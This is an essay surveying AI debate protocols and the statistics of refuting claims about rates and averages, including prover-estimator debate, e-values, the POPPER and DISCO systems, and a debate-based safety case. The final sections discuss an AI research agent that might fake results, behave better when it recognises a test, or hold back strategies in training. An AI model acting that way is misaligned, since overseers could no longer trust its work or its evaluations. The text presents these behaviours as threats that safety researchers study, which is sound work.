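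This test needs a critic that can create problems together with their solutions, and a proposer that can't tell these problems from the ones in its own argument. The first condition fails for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which turn any input into a string of digits that nobody can predict without computing it. One such problem is to find, for a given x, a w such that hashing x and w together gives a string of zeros. Anyone can check a solution, but the critic can't plant one, because choosing w first makes it no easier to find a suitable x. If the hash must instead equal a given string y, the critic can plant a solution by picking x and w at random and computing y from them.

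An honest proposer can also fail the test. Whoever created RSA-2048 could truthfully say which ranges contain its factors but still be unable to factor the critic's number. In the discussion of the post, a reader asked why a dishonest proposer couldn't answer "I don't know" to planted problems. One of the researchers replied that such answers would count against the proposer only if the planted problems were about as hard as the original ones, and that the team had no useful way to define comparable difficulty.

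### Making the proposer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the critic has to do. It no longer has to name a false statement, only to say how likely each statement is to be true, and the proposer has to find a mistake in those probabilities. They call the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. A debate runs as follows:

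1. The proposer says whether the main claim is true, and the critic states a probability that it is.
2. The proposer says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The critic states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together, for example "exactly one of these ten is false". These figures imply a new probability for the claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the proposer predicted, the proposer gains in proportion to the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, the proposer loses.
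4. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim in place of the claim. The stakes rise with each round.
5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and this ruling replaces the critic's new probability.

The critic's reward is always the negative of the proposer's. The proposer also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average if the critic initially thought the proposer's answer was likely.

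Suppose the proposer splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and both sides know that one is false but not which. The critic says exactly that, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The proposer picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the judge then checks it, the proposer gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so its average gain is

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0$$

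The obfuscated argument earns nothing, because making money from the critic's probabilities would require knowing where the error is.

However, a dishonest critic can make the same objection to a true claim. If all ten subclaims are true and the critic says that one is false, an honest proposer gains 0.1 by picking any of them. If the critic bluffs again when the proposer splits that subclaim into ten, the error in the critic's probabilities shrinks to 0.01, and after five splits it is 0.00001. Training would need something like 100,000 debates to detect that the proposer was right.

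For this reason the protocol works only for arguments that are not too sensitive to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong})\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold no matter which errors occur together. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because one error in a random place overturns the conclusion while each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong. If the claim is instead that most of 60 trials support a drug, and 40 do, then ten of those 40 have to be wrong to overturn it. Each of the 40 must therefore have a 25% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4. Over five splits, about 4^5 = 1,024 debates would then be enough to detect a bluff during training.

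An honest proposer that has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever the critic does. Against any dishonest proposer, some critic with broadly comparable computing power can limit its average reward. A proposer that answers only 60% of questions correctly gets little more than 60% of the honest minimum. An unstable argument may make an honest proposer lose the debate, but it doesn't help a dishonest one, so the protocol in effect treats unstable arguments as false.

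These averages cover many questions, so a particular debate can still reward the wrong side. The theorem is useful for training a proposer, but a hospital can't use it to decide whether to trust the ruling on one claim about statins. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since designed a protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee that covers each individual claim.

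The proof also shows only that a good enough critic exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. The bound on the critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The original main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a correction in July 2026.

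It is still unclear whether models can learn to play this game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. The critic's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the proposer's average reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method. But the result is weak evidence against the protocol, because the models often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim, and Guan and Hou kept the debates short and did not test obfuscated arguments.

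### What the protocol leaves unsolved

Beth Barnes objected to the protocol in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for a wider audience. She praised the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had described was how to do this without also rejecting honest arguments, and she thought the new protocol did not solve their original examples. The protocol's guarantee does not cover arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

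Irving agreed with the comment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using their protocol for the rest, which may offer another route for mathematics. This would still not cover knowledge that has neither a formal proof nor a stable argument. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text. The model may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for the translation that a judge could follow.

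It is uncertain how common such cases are. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence, so that no single error mattered. Brown-Cohen and Irving also recommend independent evidence, but point out that the judge needs some reason to believe it is independent. For example, ten trials that share a faulty blood test are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

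The guarantee also assumes that the critic knows roughly what the proposer knows, as a copy of the same model would. When a reader asked about a proposer that knew where the flaw was and hid it from the critic, Irving replied that the protocol would not handle a proposer much stronger than its critic.

### Is worst-case hardness the wrong measure?

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) argues that theorists have been measuring the wrong thing, and that a theory of debate should measure how quickly debaters learn to give correct answers. Most computer scientists believe that ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems in NP. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve a problem of this kind, but probably does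 so because it has learned which cases occur in nature. On this view, an AI's advantage over people lies mainly in what it has learned.

The argument does not resolve the RSA-2048 problem. Factoring seems hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones, and anyone can make a hard case by multiplying two large random primes. A dishonest proposer also chooses the subclaims and picks them for their difficulty, so what the critic has learned from naturally occurring cases may not help.

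It fits the physics debates better. They required no heavy computation, and the debaters relied on experience they could not put into a short argument. Barnes and Christiano had already said that debate suits knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning better than knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Learning therefore causes part of the problem, but it could also help the critic. A critic that picked the correct half of an argument 90% of the time would choose correctly at all 20 splits in about 12% of debates, compared with about one in a million for a critic that guessed. Even 60% accuracy would raise the chance to about 1 in 27,000. Nobody has measured this accuracy for obfuscated arguments, and measuring it would be more informative than proving a theorem about the hardest cases.

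The theorems of Lechner and colleagues do not supply it, because their ideal learner can consider every possible course of the debate. No argument is too long for such a learner, so the obfuscation problem cannot arise. Their measure, the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force the debaters to make, is also a worst-case measure.

Opposing debaters can learn badly. In one constructed example, two debaters that each try to win may answer half of all questions wrongly, however long they train, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. But cooperating here means that both debaters try to give true answers, which is what debate was supposed to bring about. A trainer could not reward them directly for this, because the true answers stay hidden in this setting.

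The result about fallible judges is more worrying for long arguments. If a learner who always gets correct rulings would make at most d mistakes, then k wrong rulings can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels, but here it may stay well above the rate of wrong rulings. A judge who has to distinguish statements that are certain from ones that are 99.9% likely will probably make many wrong rulings.

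## Claims about most cases, rates and averages

Suppose a hospital claims that at least 95% of the 10,000 prescriptions in its database are correct, and a critic finds one with the wrong dose. That error would refute the claim that every prescription is correct, but the hospital's claim allows 500 errors, so the critic would need to find 501 to refute it by counting. If the critic finds fewer, the judge also has to know how the critic found them.

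### Eight errors

The eight errors that the critic picked out are weak evidence of the error rate. A pharmacist may have told the critic where to look, or the critic may have read all 10,000 entries and found no other errors, in which case 99.92% are correct.

Now suppose the critic drew 60 entries at random and eight were wrong. If 5% of the database were wrong, such a sample would contain three errors on average, and eight or more would turn up only about 1% of the time. The sample's error rate is 13%, and the rate for the whole database plausibly lies between 6% and 25%. The judge now has good reason to reject the claim, although the critic has produced only eight of the 501 errors.

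Random sampling is usually a weaker test of a universal claim than a search for counterexamples. If only one of the 10,000 entries is wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it, while a critic who knows that one ward's software drops decimal points might find it in minutes. When the claim is statistical, cases chosen this way are misleading because they overrepresent errors. It is safest for the judge to draw the sample, after the hospital has finalized the database.

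### When a sample contains no errors

A random sample without a single failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random cases all turn out well is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this to 5% gives

$$e^{-pn}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a random sample of n cases would contain one or more failures at least about 95% of the time. Anyone can therefore calculate the detection rate of this kind of search.

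Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule for more than 30 cases, because it is less accurate for small samples. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The rule gives an upper limit of 15% for the share of pages with a typo, and the exact calculation gives 14%. After 200 clean pages, the rule's limit is 1.5%.

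The limit keeps falling as the sample grows, but it never reaches zero, so a sample cannot establish that something never happens. Establishing even a low rate can take a large sample. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 older patients on statins develop severe muscle damage, researchers would need to observe about 30,000 such patients and find no cases. The hospital's claim needs only 59 random entries if none contains an error, or 93 if one does.

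### Popper's difficulty with probability

A critic could in principle refute the hospital's claim with certainty by checking the whole database. Nobody can do that for "this coin lands heads half the time", which covers an unlimited number of tosses. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, pointed out that even a very long run of heads does not contradict this claim. The claim implies that such a run has some chance of occurring, and will occur sooner or later if the tosses continue. Many such runs do not contradict it either, since together they could be part of one longer and even less likely run.

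Popper concluded that observations can neither falsify nor verify a probability statement. He admitted that this seemed fatal to his theory of method, because physicists test such statements all the time. His answer was that physicists decide to treat extremely improbable events as ruled out, and if one occurs, they regard the hypothesis as "practically falsified". In later notes he wrote that a suitable rule of method makes probability hypotheses falsifiable, and that deciding how close a fit to demand is one of the main problems of mathematical statistics.

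This decision can be wrong even when the result is very improbable. *From Observations to Hypotheses* (2004) gives the example of someone who plays the lottery honestly, bets on a rare combination and wins. Honest players hardly ever win, but that alone does not show that this one cheated. The paper makes the same point about HIV tests. Suppose a test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 1 in 500 healthy people. If 1 person in 1,000 is infected, about two thirds of those who test positive are healthy.

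The judge therefore has to compare the claim with its alternatives. Finding eight errors in 60 entries is about 22 times as probable if 13% of the database is wrong as if 5% is. Statisticians call the probability of the data under a hypothesis the likelihood of that hypothesis. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) proposes likelihood as a measure of Popper's "corroboration", partly because Popper insisted that corroboration could not be a probability, and a likelihood is not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

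The figure of 22 makes the critic's case look stronger than it is, though, because the critic chose the alternative of 13% after seeing the errors, and that alternative fits this sample best. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) proposes to prevent this by testing a hypothesis through bets against it. People readily see that a bet counts only if the bettor stated it in advance, and that even a spectacular win may be luck.

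*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the bet as a contract between a Forecaster, who makes the claim, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The Skeptic pays one dollar and specifies how much the contract will return for each outcome. For the bet to be valid, the average return must be no more than one dollar when the claim is true. The amount the contract actually returns is the e-value, and a large e-value is evidence against the claim.

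For the database, the critic could announce that each wrong entry will double the stake and each correct one will reduce it by about 5.3%. If 5% of entries are wrong, the stake stays the same on average:

$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times 0.947\approx 1$$

If fewer are wrong, the stake tends to shrink. After eight wrong entries and 52 correct ones, one dollar has become about 15. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The critic can therefore check the total after every entry and stop at any time, which would make an ordinary significance test unreliable. In return, the test is stricter. A judge who required 20 dollars would not yet reject the claim, although eight or more errors in a fixed sample of 60 would occur only 1% of the time if the claim were true.

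### POPPER refutes the null hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system in which AI models use e-values to test scientific hypotheses. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the hypothesis it is given. For example, given "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a signalling protein of the immune system, it tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2 production. If it succeeds, it counts the original hypothesis as validated. If it runs out of tests, the original hypothesis is unvalidated but not refuted. This reverses the default of debate, where a claim stands if the critic finds nothing.

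One model proposes an observation that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70's activity is unrelated to the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. A second model tests this on existing data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no relationship. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. In the ZAP70 example, the conversion works out as

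$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The first test gave p = 1, which halved the stake to 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047 and raised the stake to 30.78. The three p-values alone would give about 61, so the system apparently halved the stake for the third test too. The final stake exceeded the threshold of 10, set for a false-validation rate of at most 10%, so POPPER declared the hypothesis validated.

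This guarantee depends on each proposed observation following from the null hypothesis, and the second test shows how easily that can fail. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells and related immune cells, and T cells also make most of the body's interleukin-2. Tissues rich in T cells would therefore show more activity of both, even if ZAP70 did not regulate interleukin-2. POPPER uses a separate model to reject irrelevant tests, but this model is somewhat lenient, rating 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly implied, compared with 77% for human raters.

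To measure false validations, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their data so that the hypotheses being tested were false. POPPER validated 8% to 10% of these false hypotheses, depending on the dataset, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Combining the p-values by Fisher's method, an older technique, gave a false validation rate of 17% to 31%. Removing the relevance check raised POPPER's rate to between 13% and 34%. But shuffling would also remove most correlations that come from a common cause, such as the number of T cells, so these figures probably understate POPPER's false validation rate on real data.

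Nine computational biologists tested some of the same hypotheses and did about as well as POPPER, though the comparison was too small to detect modest differences. POPPER was almost ten times as fast. Its results depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is weaker than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the main experiments, POPPER validated 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2. When the team analyzed the standard system's failures, the most common cause was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), and another 17% came from tests that did not follow from the null hypothesis.

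### What a critic can attack

A critic can attack the evidence for a statistical claim even when no single case can refute the claim. Suppose the hospital supports its 95% figure with an audit of 400 entries, of which 12 (3%) were wrong.

The auditor may have miscounted. One misclassified entry changes the rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the critic should recheck a random sample. If the critic rechecks 40 of the 388 entries that the auditor passed, and the judge agrees that four are wrong, about 39 of the 388 probably are. The error rate is then nearer 13% than 3%. Averages are more sensitive to single cases than shares are, because there may be no limit on how far one case can move an average. If 100 patients waited nine minutes on average, adding one overlooked patient who waited 200 minutes raises the average to almost 11 and refutes the claim that "the average wait is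 under ten minutes".

The sample may be biased. Perhaps the auditor checked only prescriptions whose paper originals were easy to find, and the staff who mislaid originals also made more typing mistakes. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same bias. The critic should ask for a random sample of the entries that the auditor's method excluded.

The denominator may be wrong. Suppose a full check finds 400 errors in 10,000 entries, or 4%. If 3,000 of the entries are cancelled prescriptions that have no dose, the rate among the others is 400 in 7,000, or 5.7%. The claim then fails if it was about prescriptions that patients received, even though the critic has not disputed any individual case. Stating the denominator before the search avoids this argument.

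The claim may also fail in a subgroup. If 150 of the 500 entries from intensive care are wrong, that ward has an error rate of 30%, but the database as a whole could still be 95% correct. Intensive care is, however, a counterexample to the universal claim that at least 95% of entries are correct in every ward. A doctor in intensive care needs the claim about every ward, but the overall claim may be enough for someone estimating the hospital's total spending on drugs.

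Subgroups also give the critic a chance to cheat. If 20 wards all meet the standard and the critic tests each at the 5% level, at least one will fail by chance up to 64% of the time. Li and colleagues describe a similar trick in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where AI researchers calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and analyse the most surprising one. The simplest safeguard is to name the subgroup before seeing the results or to test it again on new cases.

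### When the critic reports many patterns

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an AI model's failure cases from its failure modes. One picture of an orange cat is a failure case. An example of a failure mode is that the model, when asked for a cat in a kitchen, draws an orange one at least 40% of the time. This is a statistical claim, so no single picture can establish it.

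They measure the reliability of a list of such claims by its false discovery rate, the average share of the reported patterns that are false:

$$\text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{false patterns reported}}{\max(\text{patterns reported},\,1)}\right]$$

Madras and colleagues first tried methods in which one AI model queries another and reports patterns in its outputs. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which it draws too many right-handed people. Depending on the method, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false.

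An existing procedure called eBH can reduce this. The critic tests each proposed pattern on new outputs and obtains an e-value against the hypothesis that the pattern does not exist. To report k patterns out of K at a false discovery rate of at most α, the smallest of their e-values must be at least

$$\frac{K}{k\alpha}$$

If a critic tests 20 patterns and limits the false discovery rate to 10%, reporting a single pattern requires an e-value of at least 200, while five can be reported together if each reaches 40. The rule works even when the patterns are related, which is likely when they all concern one model. It lowered the false discovery rate to around 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of questions.

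Some of that loss occurs because the critic must fix K, the maximum number of patterns, before starting. If K is 100 but the critic tests only 20 patterns, the standard is five times as strict as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. However, a critic that can see the results as they come in could stop adding patterns just when a false one happened to look good. The main version of DISCO therefore shows the model that chooses the patterns only the broad range of each e-value. DISCO found more true patterns than comparable methods while keeping the false discovery rate within the 10% limit.

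No list of true patterns exists for these models, so the team estimated the rates by trying to reproduce each pattern with 100 new questions. A pattern can pass this check and still depend on how the critic worded its prompts. Even with a 10% limit on false reports, a developer who receives 50 patterns should expect up to about five to be false, without knowing which.

### Checking a majority at random

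A critic can sometimes test a statistical claim without looking for errors at all. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that people would accept if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 600 papers, and the proposer lists 400 that do. If the claim is false, at most 300 of the papers really support it, so at least 100 of the 400 are on the list wrongly. A critic who picks one paper from the list at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of these. The chance that ten random checks catch at least one is

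$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10}\approx 94\%$$

Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says 50 support the claim. If even one of those 50 doesn't, there is no majority, so the critic has to check all 50 to be sure. Ten random checks would find a single miscounted paper only 20% of the time. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the critic can therefore object that an argument is too sensitive, meaning errors in too few of its statements would overturn the conclusion, and the proposer loses if the objection is correct.

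Sensitivity is the same quantity, ρ, that decides whether an argument is stable enough for prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, the critic gives each statement i a weight t_i of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 over every set B of statements whose errors would together overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such } B$$

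The critic then picks statement i with probability t_i/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the critic finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. With a majority of 400 out of 600 papers, it takes 100 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each of the 400 gets a weight of 1/100 and ρ is 4. With a majority of 50 out of 99, one error is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

A claim about all cases requires all n statements to be true, so each statement needs a weight of 1 and ρ is n. This is the highest sensitivity possible for any combination of n statements, because a weight of 1 on every statement always satisfies the condition. For "all 10,000 entries are correct", ρ is 10,000.

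The hospital's 95% claim can be far less sensitive, but only if the hospital marks well above 9,500 entries as correct. If it marks 9,700 as correct, the claim fails only if at least 201 of those entries are wrong. Then ρ is about 48, and about 143 random checks would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If the hospital marks exactly 9,500 as correct, a single error overturns the claim and ρ is 9,500.

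Whether a paper is correct may itself need an argument, so the protocol can repeat these steps:

1. The proposer breaks the claim into statements and says which are true. These answers must imply the claim.
2. The critic calculates ρ. If it is above a limit agreed in advance, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks a statement at random with the probabilities above, and the proposer breaks it down in the same way.
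4. After d rounds, the judge checks the one statement that remains. If the proposer's answer is wrong, the proposer loses.

If each round follows an error with probability at least 1/ρ, a run of d rounds catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the number of runs needed grows in proportion to ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, ρ^d is 64, and about 190 runs are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each breakdown had 99 statements, checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, statements. The critic doesn't need to know which statement is wrong, so an obfuscated argument gives the proposer no advantage. Barnes and Christiano had already noted in 2020 that random checks are enough for an argument that stays correct unless it contains many flaws.

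Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, must ask the judge at least 0.9ρ^d questions. If it asks fewer questions, the checker would probably miss some set of errors that overturns the conclusion. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and an honest critic helps. The proof treats the judge as a black box that answers one question at a time, so a protocol might do better if answers to some questions revealed something about others.

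As in prover-estimator debate, the rule against sensitive arguments can make an honest proposer lose with a true claim. Li and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

The judge's mistakes are also a problem, because the theorem assumes the judge is always right. A judge who wrongly rejects 1 paper in 20 would reject at least one of an honest proposer's papers in 40% of debates with ten checks. With 400 listed papers, the judge could make 60 random checks and reject the claim only if at least eight fail. An honest proposer would then lose about 1% of the time, as in the database example, and the judge would accept a false claim less than 1% of the time.

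### Scoring stated probabilities

A proposer may attach a probability to a single statement, such as "this paper is correct with probability 98%". One wrong paper does not refute this, since the proposer expected 2% of such statements to be wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that just declaring a winner in each debate rewards exaggeration. Suppose the right probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater seems to have given the better answer whenever the statement turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

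They recommend a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to a debater who states the probability it actually believes. One such rule scores a debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For a statement whose true probability is q, a debater who states r scores on average

$$q\ln r+(1-q)\ln(1-r)$$

This is highest when r equals q. Over 100 statements like the one above, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points over the honest debater on each of the 98 true ones, or 2 points in all. On each of the two false ones, it loses 5.3 points, so it ends up about 8.6 points behind.

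The choice of scoring rule matters when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Squared error is also a proper rule, but it would put the exaggerator only about 0.04 points behind over the same 100 statements, and a few lucky results could easily hide that difference during training. Under the logarithmic rule, however, one confident mistake can outweigh hundreds of good answers, even when the judge made the mistake.

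Debaters also need to say how the probability of one claim depends on whether another is true, as the critic does in prover-estimator debate. If the honest debater knows that exactly one of A and B is false but not which, Barnes and Christiano have it give A a probability of 50%, and B a probability of zero if A is true.

### Bounding an error rate without excluding every error

People who rely on an AI system may need a limit on its error rate or an assurance that it will never make a certain kind of error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, bases its argument on a limit on the error rate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking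 results.

In the sketch, the company trains the agent through debate until it answers wrongly in at most a small fraction ε of cases. The company keeps training the agent while it is in use so that the error rate does not rise. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends out a research paper after about 12 hours, and is then reset. The last step of the argument is that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with error rate ε will not take that many in one run.

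Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 30. The agent then takes ten bad actions on average, and if its errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But an average rate doesn't determine how the errors are spread. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth also has an error rate of 1%. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and say the argument works only if separate runs cannot coordinate. They also add a check on the finished paper, and the company uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row.

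The argument fails if a single bad action can cause a disaster. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 independent actions have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including no errors. To bring the risk of any error in those actions below 1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 randomly sampled actions without an error. The sample would also be biased if the agent behaved better when it recognised a test. Training during use addresses this in low-stakes settings, because the company keeps correcting the agent on its real work, but correction after a disaster comes too late.

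Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument even in the low-stakes setting. One reason is that nobody can yet show that a model in training has tried all the strategies that would earn a high reward, so it might be holding some back. For high-stakes settings, they suggest holding debates about possible actions before the agent takes any of them, which would lower the error rate further. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes about severe errors, so the remaining errors would mostly be harmless. Testing this would require measuring the rates of mild and severe errors separately, and severe errors may be too rare to measure by random sampling.
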